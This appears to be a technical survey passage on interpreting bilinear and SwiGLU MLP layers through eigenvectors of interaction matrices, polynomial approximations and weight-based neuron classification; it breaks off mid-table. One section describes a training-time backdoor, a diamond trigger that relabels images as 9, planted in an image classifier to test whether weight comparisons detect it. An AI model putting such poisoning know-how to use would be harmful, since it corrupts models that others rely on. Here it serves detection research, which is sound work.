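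According to Pearce and colleagues, this eigenvector is enough to do the task. Two smaller eigenvectors sharpened the boundary between the classes in ways specific to the training images, and disappeared with stronger regularisation. Biases mattered here, unlike in the digit classifiers, because the model has to compare the similarity with a threshold.

The result shows that the decomposition can recover a rule that somebody else chose. But the rule suited the method, because "similar to the target or its complement" is nearly a squared dot product, which is what one eigenvector computes. A rule that depended on several overlapping patterns would be a harder test, because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular even when the patterns are not.

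### Language: from "swim" to negation

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues first analyzed a language model, using a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For the output "swim", with the average of other verbs subtracted, one positive eigenvector responded when the subject was an aquatic animal. A strong negative eigenvector made "swim" less likely when the context already contained words related to swimming. They suggested that it cancels crude predictions already in the residual stream so that the MLP layer can replace them with better ones. The top positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which needs a verb next, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit".

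Their later, more detailed example uses a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters, a residual stream 512 wide, and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers, with 30 features active at a time, and then computed from the weights how pairs of input features affect an output feature.

The example involves two output features in layer 4, both of which activate on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The feature that Pearce and colleagues call "not-good" then makes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely, despite its name. The "not-bad" feature does the same for "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The cosine between their decoder directions is −0.975, so the directions are almost exactly opposite.

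For the not-good feature, the table of the 15 largest interactions has a simple pattern:

- Input features that promote negative words interact strongly and positively with features for negation tokens.
- Each of these features has almost no interaction with itself, so neither type can activate the not-good feature alone.
- The table's one feature for positive sentiment interacts with the opposite sign.

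Interactions between different features typically have a standard deviation of 0.004, and those in the table are much larger. The layer is computing an AND of two conditions, moving the output towards "good" when the context would lead to "bad" and the current token is "not".

The eigenvalues have the same structure. Two stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and keeping only these gives the approximation

0.62 (v₊·x)² − 0.66 (v₋·x)²

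Suppose that a feature promoting negative words contributes 1 to both dot products, while a negation feature contributes 1 to the first and −1 to the second. (These values are for illustration.)

| Active input features | v₊·x | v₋·x | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 1 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Negation | 1 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 2 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −2 | −2.64 |

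As in the AND gate x₁x₂, the two terms nearly cancel unless both kinds of feature are present. Pearce and colleagues at one point describe the features in the first row as promoting positive sentiment, which contradicts their account of the interaction table.

The two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's actual activation across text, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The squared correlation is the share of variance that the best straight-line fit explains, which is 44 percent across text and 58 percent on active inputs. Correlation also ignores scale and offset, so an approximation that was always twice as large as it should be would have the same correlation. The two eigenvectors therefore capture the feature's main tendency but don't reconstruct its activation.

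Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked this circuit. The circuit shows that a bilinear layer can contain a computation this easy to read, but not how common such computations are. They did not remove the two eigenvectors from the model and measure whether it still predicted "good" after "not", so this circuit lacks the kind of causal evidence found for the image classifiers.

### How many eigenvectors a language feature needs

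To go beyond one example, Pearce and colleagues measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate each SAE feature in a layer. They used the TinyStories model and two larger bilinear transformers trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a dataset of web pages. One of the larger models has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million parameters. In each of the three models, they chose a layer about two thirds of the way up and used the output SAE's features as output directions.

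With a single eigenvector per feature, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had correlations above 0.75. In random examples, the approximation often followed the largest activations well and did worst on weakly active features.

All these correlations were computed only on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues excluded the other inputs because noise dominates them. An approximation can therefore be large on many inputs where the feature is inactive without lowering its correlation. Such false positives matter to anyone using two eigenvectors to predict when a feature will activate.

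The results also depend heavily on the SAE. In the 335-million-parameter model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of the layer 12 MLP, each for twice as long as the one before, and repeated the two-eigenvector test:

| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
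| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Loss recovered measures how much of the model's performance is kept when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output. Both standard measures of SAE quality changed little, while the correlation more than tripled. The MLP weights stayed the same, so the change came entirely from the SAE. Pearce and colleagues read this as a hidden transition near the end of SAE training, after which the features match the layer's simple computations. That would be encouraging, but it also means that an average of 0.65 depends on the particular SAE and its training data as well as on the layer.

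Bilinear layers can also serve as dictionaries. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes autoencoders whose features are quadratic functions of a language model's activations. The individual directions they find vary, but the subspace those directions span is stable. If this holds more widely, interpreting the subspace a feature lies in may be safer than interpreting any one direction in it.

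### Stacking bilinear layers

There are few follow-up studies, and most use small networks. In their 2026 survey of tensor methods for language models, Tarasov and colleagues counted only three substantive works on interpretability. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer MNIST classifier, using each eigenvector of the upper layer as an output direction for the lower one. Most digits had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the upper layer. For the digit 6, sharp lines specific to a 6 fed the positive eigenvector, while vague 6-like shapes fed the negative one. Pearce and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that this separates real 6s from lookalikes, which match the vague shapes but not the sharp lines.

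In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) simplified a stack of bilinear layers without producing a tree of eigenvectors. They trained a network of three bilinear layers, each 256 wide, on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. A linear model can solve MNIST but reaches only 23 percent accuracy on SVHN, while their network reached about 85 percent.

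Their algorithm first works from the input upwards, replacing each layer's tensor with one whose output directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and moving the leftover factor into the next layer. This does not change what the network computes. It then works from the output downwards and finds, for the connection between each pair of layers, the directions that matter most to the network as a whole. Finally, it discards the least important directions. Because there is one set of directions for each connection, the amount of computation grows in proportion to depth, but it also grows with the fourth power of the width.

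Dooms and colleagues removed about 70 percent of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90 percent with a small drop. An ordinary SVD of each layer missed this structure. Here is the effective number of dimensions at each connection, from input to output, by the two methods:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of each layer | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
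| Whole-network algorithm | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

An SVD of one layer includes every direction the layer can produce, even those that later layers don't use. A layer can therefore look complicated in isolation even when the network uses very little of its output.

The simplified network was almost linear in its first two layers. About 90 percent of the norm of their interaction matrices came from products with the constant coordinate, which are linear in the input. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the lower layers were linear, and the resulting images resembled digits. Because most of the multiplying happens in one layer, the network is easier to interpret but is a weaker test of whether the method works on deep networks. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have interactions across layers that are harder to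 understand. A ReLU network was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate at each depth from one to four layers.

### Comparing models from their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the weights to detect changes in what a network computes, without interpreting individual eigenvectors. Their measure, tensor similarity, is a cosine between the functions that two networks compute, averaged over Gaussian inputs but calculated from the weights. To test it, they trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on SVHN, then added a backdoor in a second phase of training, in which 10 percent of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The model then classified 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9. It was still 81 percent accurate on clean test images, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

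They computed the similarity between every pair of saved checkpoints. They then took the average for pairs on the same side of the start of the attack and subtracted the average for pairs on opposite sides. A larger difference means the measure separates the two phases more clearly.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
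| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity also identified the affected output, without needing the trigger, but it requires a checkpoint from before the attack and does not reveal that the trigger is a diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown detection more thoroughly than attribution to particular components.

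The team used the same measure to track a bilinear layer as it learned modular addition. Validation accuracy jumped from chance to perfect, but the layer's function kept changing long afterward as its Fourier frequencies settled. The team also applied the measure to a language model with two bilinear attention layers and no MLP layers, and found sharp transitions that were blurred in other measures. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers* also starts with a two-layer attention-only model, trained on a toy language. Its weights show word-pair rules, such as "alice" being followed by "sees" 70 percent of the time. These models show that the algebra extends to attention, but leave open whether deep bilinear MLP layers in a language model are readable.

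### Removing parts of a bilinear network

Ablation gives more direct evidence about what a network uses. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) built a game-playing agent from bilinear layers, most of them convolutions, which apply the same weights to every patch of the image. The agent matched and sometimes beat a ReLU version on four simple video games. In one of them, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. For each action, the last hidden layer had one very large positive eigenvalue and many other sizeable ones. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent still succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time.

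The convolutional layers gave a less informative result. Oozeer and colleagues report that the agent recovered its full performance when they kept two eigenvectors per output channel. But each channel is a single product of two linear functions of the input, with no down projection to mix it with others, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping both leaves the layer unchanged. When they kept only one per channel, which does change the network, the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves. It also solved them, more slowly, with the whole last convolutional layer removed, so the agent can succeed at this game even when the network is heavily damaged.

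In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether one skill can be removed from a network without harming another. They split the input into three blocks and trained networks to output the sum of two interactions, one between blocks 1 and 2 and one between blocks 2 and 3. Every neuron that stayed active in the bilinear network specialised in one of the two interactions, whereas most neurons in the ReLU network responded to all three blocks. Pruning could remove nearly all of the first interaction from the bilinear network while keeping over 90 percent of the second. In the ReLU network, both interactions declined together.

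The target in this experiment is a sum of products, which a bilinear layer can represent exactly and a ReLU layer can only approximate. Nema and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for tasks without this algebraic structure. They also prove that the components of an interaction matrix can be learned independently of one another, but the proof assumes idealised training with small initial weights and a squared loss.

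Nema and colleagues included SwiGLU and GeGLU networks in some of their other tests. In one, networks learned to predict the next number in a cycle of 400. The researchers turned each network's predicted probabilities into a transition matrix and repeatedly multiplied it by itself to predict further ahead. The bilinear network's matrix stayed accurate for about 80 steps, with GeGLU and SwiGLU close behind, while ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks failed in under 10. This test partly measures confidence, because any probability a network gives to wrong numbers spreads further with each multiplication. A network that always ranks the right number first would stay correct indefinitely if it passed on only its top answer. Still, GeGLU and SwiGLU behaved much more like the bilinear network than like the ungated ones, which suggests that multiplying by a gate matters more here than the exact function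 applied to the gate.

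## Approximating a pretrained SwiGLU layer by a quadratic or linear function

Llama, Qwen and most other open-weight models keep SiLU on the gate, so their MLP layers have no exact interaction matrices. To use the bilinear tools on such a model, a researcher has to approximate the layer, retrain the model without SiLU, or settle for a description that holds on one input at a time. Below, F(x) is a SwiGLU layer without biases, and B(x) is the bilinear layer with the same three weight matrices:

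F(x) = Σ_i SiLU(g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i

B(x) = Σ_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i

### Small gate readings

Near zero, the sigmoid has the power series 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 − … Multiplying it by z gives

SiLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + z⁶/480 − …

With z = g·x, one neuron's activation is therefore

½(g·x)(u·x) + ¼(g·x)²(u·x) − (1/48)(g·x)⁴(u·x) + …

The first term, summed over neurons, is ½B(x). When all its gate readings are close to zero, a SwiGLU layer therefore outputs roughly half of what the bilinear layer B does, and the eigenvectors of B's interaction matrices apply to the SwiGLU layer with their eigenvalues halved. The next term is cubic. It multiplies the square of the gate reading by the up reading, which adds interactions among three features.

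The table shows how well the series does as we add terms.

| Terms kept | z = 0.5 | z = 3 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to z | 0.2500 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| up to z² | 0.3125 | 3.75 | 6.00 |
| up to z⁴ | 0.3112 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
| up to z⁶ | 0.3112 | 3.58 | 9.20 |
| up to z⁸ | 0.3112 | 2.20 | −4.62 |
| SiLU(z) | 0.3112 | 2.86 | 3.93 |

At z = 0.5, the first term is 20 percent too small, and adding the second brings the error below half a percent. At z = 3, the series converges slowly. Each new term is about 91 percent as large as the one before, so the partial sums alternate above and below the true value for many terms before settling. At z = 4, adding terms makes the approximation worse. This happens because the sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e^(−z), is zero at z = πi and z = −πi. A power series around zero cannot converge beyond the nearest such point, so this one converges only for real z with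 |z| < π.

Negative gate readings are harder on the half-bilinear approximation than positive ones. At z = −3 it gives −1.5, while SiLU(−3) is −0.14.

### Large gate readings

For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z. The shortfall is z/(1 + e^z), which is 0.14 at z = 3 and 0.03 at z = 5. The neuron's activation is then about (g·x)(u·x), twice the first Taylor term. For strongly negative z, the neuron contributes almost nothing.

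If every gate reading were strongly positive or strongly negative, the layer would act as a full-strength bilinear layer containing only its open neurons. We could compute interaction matrices for those neurons, but the set changes with the input. As in Sharkey's argument about ReLU layers, we cannot tell which neurons are open without first evaluating the gate.

Gate readings in real models fit neither extreme well. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) presents histograms for several layers of LLaMA-2 in which about 70 percent of the gate readings are negative. It treats the SiLU outputs for these readings as close to zero, which ignores SiLU's dip below zero. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found SiLU close to the identity in only one of six models, LLaMA-2-7B, even on first tokens, where a few channels can carry extremely large values.

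### An exact identity

One relation between F and B holds at any size of reading. Since sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1,

SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z · sigmoid(z) + z · sigmoid(−z) = z

Replacing x by −x flips the sign of both readings, so one neuron's activations on x and −x add up to

SiLU(g·x)(u·x) + SiLU(−g·x)(−u·x) = [SiLU(g·x) − SiLU(−g·x)](u·x) = (g·x)(u·x)

Summing over neurons gives F(x) + F(−x) = B(x). For example, a neuron with readings 2 and 1.5 on x has activation 2.64. On −x, its readings are −2 and −1.5 and its activation is 0.36. The two activations add up to 3, which is 2 × 1.5.

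*Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves the one-dimensional case, in which both readings equal x and the sum is x², as part of an argument about how a network can compute squared distances. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* gives the whole-layer version, which agrees with the derivation above. The identity also holds for GeGLU, because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, and it holds with RMSNorm, because negating the stream vector negates its normalised version. It fails if the layer has biases, because they keep their sign when x changes sign.

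Any function is the sum of an even part, which is the same at x and −x, and an odd part, which changes sign. The identity shows that the even part of a SwiGLU layer is exactly ½B(x). Subtracting F(−x) from F(x) instead of adding it gives the odd part, so in full

F(x) = ½B(x) + ½ Σ_i h(g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i, where h(z) = z · tanh(z/2)

For small z, h(z) is about z²/2, and for large z it is about |z|. Within one neuron, the odd part equals the even part times tanh(g·x/2), which is 0.24 when g·x is 0.5, 0.91 when it is 3 and −0.91 when it is −3. At 3, the two parts reinforce each other and the neuron's output is close to (g·x)(u·x). At −3, they nearly cancel. All of the gating is therefore in the odd part, and keeping only ½B(x) gives a layer whose neurons never switch off. The odd part also distinguishes the gate vector from the up vector, because swapping g and u changes h(g·x)(u·x) but leaves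 B unchanged.

So the eigenvectors of B exactly describe the average of F(x) and F(−x). But a language model that receives x may never receive −x, and on x alone the odd part of F is small only if the gate readings are small.

### Least-squares polynomials

A Taylor series is most accurate at the point it is expanded around. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead looked for the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error over a distribution of inputs. They assumed a Gaussian with a given mean and covariance because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with that mean and covariance, and so makes the fewest further assumptions about the data. They wanted to learn about the model rather than a particular dataset.

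The best linear fit comes from ordinary regression. Its slope for an output f is Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f), and its constant makes the mean of the fit equal the mean of f. We would normally estimate these averages from samples, but with Gaussian inputs every reading is Gaussian too, and the averages reduce to one-variable integrals. For an ungated neuron with activation function φ and reading Y, Stein's lemma gives Cov(φ(Y), x_j) = Cov(Y, x_j) E[φ′(Y)].

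A gated neuron needs one more step, because its activation already contains a product. Let Y be the gate reading and Z the up reading. The regression needs E[SiLU(Y) Z x_j] for each input channel j. Regress Z and x_j on Y:

Z = α₁ + β₁Y + ε₁

x_j = α₂ + β₂Y + ε₂

The residuals ε₁ and ε₂ have mean zero and are uncorrelated with Y. For jointly Gaussian variables this makes them independent of Y. Now multiply the two lines together, multiply by SiLU(Y) and take the average. Terms with a single residual vanish, and the term with both leaves their covariance:

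E[SiLU(Y) Z x_j] = β₁β₂ E[SiLU(Y)Y²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁) E[SiLU(Y)Y] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)) E[SiLU(Y)]

In the last term of their printed formula, Belrose and Rigg multiply α₁α₂ by the covariance when they should add the two. For example, if we replace SiLU with the constant 1 and take Z and x_j to be the same variable, with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of Y, the left side is 1. The corrected formula also gives 1, but the printed one gives 0. The general theorem from which they derive the formula also gives the sum.

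A quadratic fit also uses every product x_j x_k as a regressor, so it needs averages with one more input coordinate as a factor. The same substitution handles these averages. The remaining one-variable integrals have closed forms for ReLU and GELU, and a standard numerical integration rule is accurate enough for SiLU.

For a SwiGLU layer without biases and Gaussian inputs centred on zero, the even–odd split gives most of the answer without any integrals. Since x and −x are equally likely, even and odd functions are uncorrelated, and we can fit the two parts separately. The even part is ½B(x), which is already quadratic, so the best quadratic fit is ½B(x) plus a linear map fitted to the odd part. The quadratic part has the same eigenvectors we would get by deleting SiLU. Least squares adds the linear map and a measure of the error.

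For a single neuron we can calculate that error. Suppose its two readings are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The shares of its variance then depend only on the standard deviation of the gate reading:

| Standard deviation of the gate reading | Half-bilinear term | Linear term | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 56.9% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
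| very large | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

The fit is better than you would expect from the Taylor series, and it does not fail when gate readings exceed π. But it still leaves about a fifth of this neuron's variance unexplained when the gate reading varies by 1 or more.

In LLaMA-2, with about 70 percent of gate readings negative, the assumption of a zero mean is doubtful. For a Gaussian with any mean, the quadratic part of the best fit is half the average matrix of second derivatives. For one neuron, with S its symmetric matrix (gu' + ug')/2, this is

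E[SiLU′(Y)] S + ½ E[SiLU″(Y) Z] gg'

If Y and Z both have mean zero, the first coefficient is ½ and the second is zero, so the fit is again the half-bilinear layer. If Y has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the first coefficient falls to about 0.18, and with mean +1 it rises to 0.82. A fit with realistic means therefore gives less weight to neurons whose gates are usually closed, and its eigenvectors can differ from those of B. Measuring the means and covariances requires running the model on text, so the method no longer uses the weights alone.

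### How good the fits are

Belrose and Rigg report that quadratic fits explain over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs of an ungated ReLU classifier with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They measured the fit on samples from a mixture of Gaussians, one per digit. People have trouble telling these samples from real digits, but residual stream vectors in a language model may be much less Gaussian.

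They could not compute the quadratic fit for the mixture directly either. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 products, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. The second-derivative formula avoids this matrix, but only for a single Gaussian. They instead computed the coefficients for a standard Gaussian, where the matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

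Two further results suggest that the fits capture something the classifier uses. Between roughly 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear fit became sharply worse while the quadratic fit stayed about as good as before, which Belrose and Rigg interpret as a phase in which the network learns mainly quadratic features. They also removed from the images the ten input directions that the linear fit depends on. Removing four brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50 percent, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the original network's inputs, not just from comparing outputs.

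Belrose and Rigg derived the formulas for gated layers but left transformers to future work. A limited search found no published test of a quadratic fit on the MLP layers of a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. The closest evidence comes from linear fits, and the clearest numbers are for GPT-2, whose MLP layers are not gated.

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports the exact least-squares linear fit for each of the twelve MLP blocks in three models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. In GPT-2, the fit explains 99.6 percent of the variance in block 2 but only 22 percent in block 8. Pythia is the same size as GPT-2 and also uses GELU, but different blocks are close to linear, so the pattern depends on training and not just on the architecture.

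The same study shows that fitting such maps by gradient descent can understate how well they approximate a layer. On one early GPT-2 block, a linear map trained for 3,000 steps explained about 25 percent of the variance, while the exact solution explained 95 percent. Training had not converged because the activations are so unevenly scaled. One output feature has about 100 times the median variance, so a fit can also explain most of the total variance by predicting a few high-variance features well.

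Measuring how much the approximation worsens the model's predictions avoids that problem. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced MLP layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium with fitted linear maps and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In GPT-2 Medium, 70 percent of layers could be made fully linear with a perplexity increase below 3 percent, and in four layers the replacement improved perplexity. Which computations need the nonlinearity depends on context. The tokens that consistently needed it on one body of text did not predict which tokens needed it on another, with a correlation close to zero.

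These results may not carry over to SwiGLU. An ungated neuron is nearly linear whenever its reading stays on one side of zero, but a gated neuron with an open gate still multiplies two readings. If the readings have means m and n and deviations a and b, their product is mn + mb + na + ab, and a linear map misses the ab term. A linear fit therefore works well only if the deviations are small compared with the means.

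### Removing SiLU by fine-tuning

Pearce and colleagues tried to make the bilinear algebra exact by changing the model. During further training, they lowered the β of Swish from 1, where Swish is SiLU, to 0. The series for Swish is z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48 + …, so lowering β shrinks every term except the first. At β = 0 the layer is exactly a bilinear layer multiplied by one half, and this factor can be folded into the down projection.

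Pearce and colleagues used TinyLlama-1.1B, a model with SwiGLU layers pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β linearly to zero, where the layers become bilinear, over 120 million tokens of FineWeb, then trained for another 280 million with β at zero. They also trained the same model on the same data with β kept at 1. The bilinear model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than this control's, equivalent to about 5 percent higher perplexity, and the gap was still closing. The procedure used 400 million tokens, about 0.013 percent of the original pretraining, and ran on a single GPU. They tried only one schedule and expected a better one to reduce the gap.

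They give only the difference for that run, but *Weight-based Decomposition* contains absolute validation losses from earlier runs on the same model:

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| SiLU kept | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear models have a lower loss than the original because fine-tuning adapted them to FineWeb, which differs from TinyLlama's pretraining data. The fine-tuned model that kept SiLU is a fairer comparison. The bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than that model's after 105 million tokens and 0.060 higher after 500 million. The second comparison favours the bilinear model, which had nearly five times as much fine-tuning, though Pearce and colleagues say the SiLU model had stopped improving by 105 million tokens. Setting β to zero at the start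 led to the same loss as lowering it gradually over 105 million tokens.

So a trained SwiGLU model can become bilinear with a small increase in loss. This doesn't show that the original model was close to bilinear, although Pearce and colleagues titled their appendix "Your transformer is secretly bilinear". Before fine-tuning, a neuron with a gate reading of −5 outputs about −0.03 times its up reading. Setting β to zero changes that factor to −2.5, and training has to compensate in every neuron whose gate used to close. The earlier paper warns that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and recommends studying and using the bilinear model itself. Neither paper compares the two models neuron by neuron, so it remains unclear whether eigenvectors from the converted model would explain anything about the original.

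### Linear maps for a single input

It is also possible to leave the model unchanged and give up on a description that covers all inputs. Take a particular input x* and treat the SiLU outputs at x* as constants. The layer becomes a linear map of x:

M(x*) x = Σ_i SiLU(g_i·x*)(u_i·x) d_i

At x = x*, this equals F(x*) exactly. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extended the idea to whole models by also treating the attention weights and the scale factor in each normalisation step as constants. The model's output vector is then the sum of each input token's embedding multiplied by a matrix for that token. Golden tested Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. At 32-bit precision, the relative error of the reconstruction was about one part in a million, which is rounding error.

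Multiplying the model's ordinary gradient by the input does not reproduce the output. For the earlier neuron with readings 2 and 1.5 and activation 2.64, it gives SiLU′(2) × 2 × 1.5 + 2.64 = 5.91, because the gradient accounts for changes in both factors of the product. Treating the gate as a constant removes the first term and leaves the activation, 2.64.

Golden then computed the singular value decomposition of the matrices. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the matrices had very low rank. Their leading output directions decoded to possible next words, including "most" and "one". Their leading input directions decoded to prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to the prompt.

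The tiny error confirms that the calculation is correct, but it is weak evidence for the interpretation, because many other matrices reproduce the same output. For instance, we could keep the gate reading as the variable and treat sigmoid(g·x*) and u·x* as constants:

M₂(x*) x = Σ_i sigmoid(g_i·x*)(u_i·x*)(g_i·x) d_i

This also equals F(x*) at x = x*, but its input directions come from gate vectors rather than up vectors. Choosing between the two maps means choosing how to divide credit between the factors of a product. Neither map predicts what the layer does when the input changes. Golden notes that the reconstruction holds only at x*, not near it, so each new sequence needs a new set of matrices.

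We could avoid choosing between the two readings by fixing only the sigmoid factor at its value at x*. The layer would then be a bilinear layer in which each neuron has weight sigmoid(g_i·x*), and we could compute an interaction matrix and its eigenvectors for any output direction. Gate and up vectors would play the same role in this matrix, but it too would be specific to x*.

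## Classifying gated neurons by their weights in released models

Comparing a SwiGLU neuron's gate, up and down vectors with one another shows whether the neuron writes along a direction that it also reads. This is a more modest goal than describing what the whole layer computes, as quadratic and linear approximations do, but it requires no approximation and no text, so it works on any released model. Gerstner and Schütze compared these vectors for every neuron in twelve models, which took less than a minute per model on a single GPU.

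### Six classes from two cosines

An ungated neuron has one input vector and one output vector, so a single cosine describes how they relate. If the cosine is close to 1, the neuron adds more of the direction it detects. If it is close to −1, the neuron removes that direction, and if it is close to 0, the neuron writes a different direction.

A gated neuron has two input vectors, gate and up. Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by the signed cosine between the up and down vectors and the absolute cosine between the gate and down vectors. They ignore the sign of the gate–down cosine because it depends on the arbitrary orientation of the up and down vectors. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

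| Class | cos(u, d) | Size of cos(g, d) | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | adds more of the direction that both input vectors detect |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens the up vector's direction |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | removes the direction that both input vectors detect |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens the up vector's direction |
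| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | writes along the gate's direction, in proportion to the up reading |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | writes a direction that neither input vector detects |

Suppose r is the direction for "review" as the next word. In an ideal enrichment neuron, g, u and d all equal r. If r·x is 2, then g·x and u·x are both 2. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the neuron adds 1.76 × 2 × r = 3.52r. An ideal depletion neuron has the same g and u but d = −r, so it subtracts the same amount.

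In an ideal conditional enrichment neuron, u and d still equal r, but the gate vector detects something unrelated, such as a context that calls for a verb. When the gate is open, the neuron adds r if the up reading is positive and subtracts r if it is negative, which strengthens the existing tendency. A conditional depletion neuron does the opposite. In a proportional change neuron, g and d lie along r, and u detects the verb context. This neuron promotes "review" when the context calls for a verb and suppresses it otherwise.

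These descriptions reverse when the gate reading is slightly negative. If r·x is −1, the depletion neuron's activation is −0.27 × −1 = 0.27, so it adds 0.27 × (−r) to a stream that already points away from "review". The neuron therefore weakly reinforces the component it would be expected to remove. OLMo-7B's "again" neuron, 31.9634, is a depletion neuron that does this after words like "once".

The classification does not use the cosine between the gate and up vectors. In the ideal cases, the other two cosines determine it, but at a threshold of 0.5 they do not always. If g and u are perpendicular unit vectors and d = (g + u)/√2, then d has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the neuron counts as an enrichment neuron even though it reads two unrelated directions. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron atypical when its gate–up cosine does not match its class.

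### What a cosine of 0.5 means

The cosine between two independent random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 1/64, or 0.016. The threshold is 32 standard deviations from zero, so no neuron would cross it by chance.

However, trained weight vectors are not independent random directions. If many vectors in a layer share a component, even unrelated ones will have sizeable cosines. A stricter baseline keeps the layer's own vectors but shuffles the down vectors among neurons. Oh and colleagues did this 999 times for each model they trained with ungated GELU layers. In the trained models, their measure of how well input and output vectors match was higher for the real pairing than for any shuffled one. In untrained models, the real pairing scored within the shuffled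 range. At least in those models, training produced the relation between a neuron's input and output vectors.

The squared cosine is the share of the down vector's squared length that lies along the up vector, so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a share of only a quarter. Up–down cosines stay clearly below 1 in the twelve models, and within about ±0.8 in GPT-2. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that these neurons rarely just amplify a direction and more often add something related to it, such as "Dublin" for "Ireland".

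The name "orthogonal output" can mislead. A neuron with an up–down cosine of 0.3 falls below the threshold and so belongs to this class, even though its cosine is 19 standard deviations from zero. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted all the neurons of a layer, they found no cluster around zero. Many orthogonal output neurons were in clusters shifted towards enrichment or depletion, so the six classes divide a continuous distribution.

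### Patterns across layers and models

In all twelve models, the median up–down cosine is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze present Llama-3.2-3B as representative. In that model, 25 percent of neurons write to a direction they read, meaning they fall into one of the five classes other than orthogonal output. The share reaches 50 percent in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few neurons in late layers that write to a direction they read are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

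For OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze give counts for the whole model. The totals below combine typical and atypical neurons.

| Class | Neurons | Share of all neurons | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
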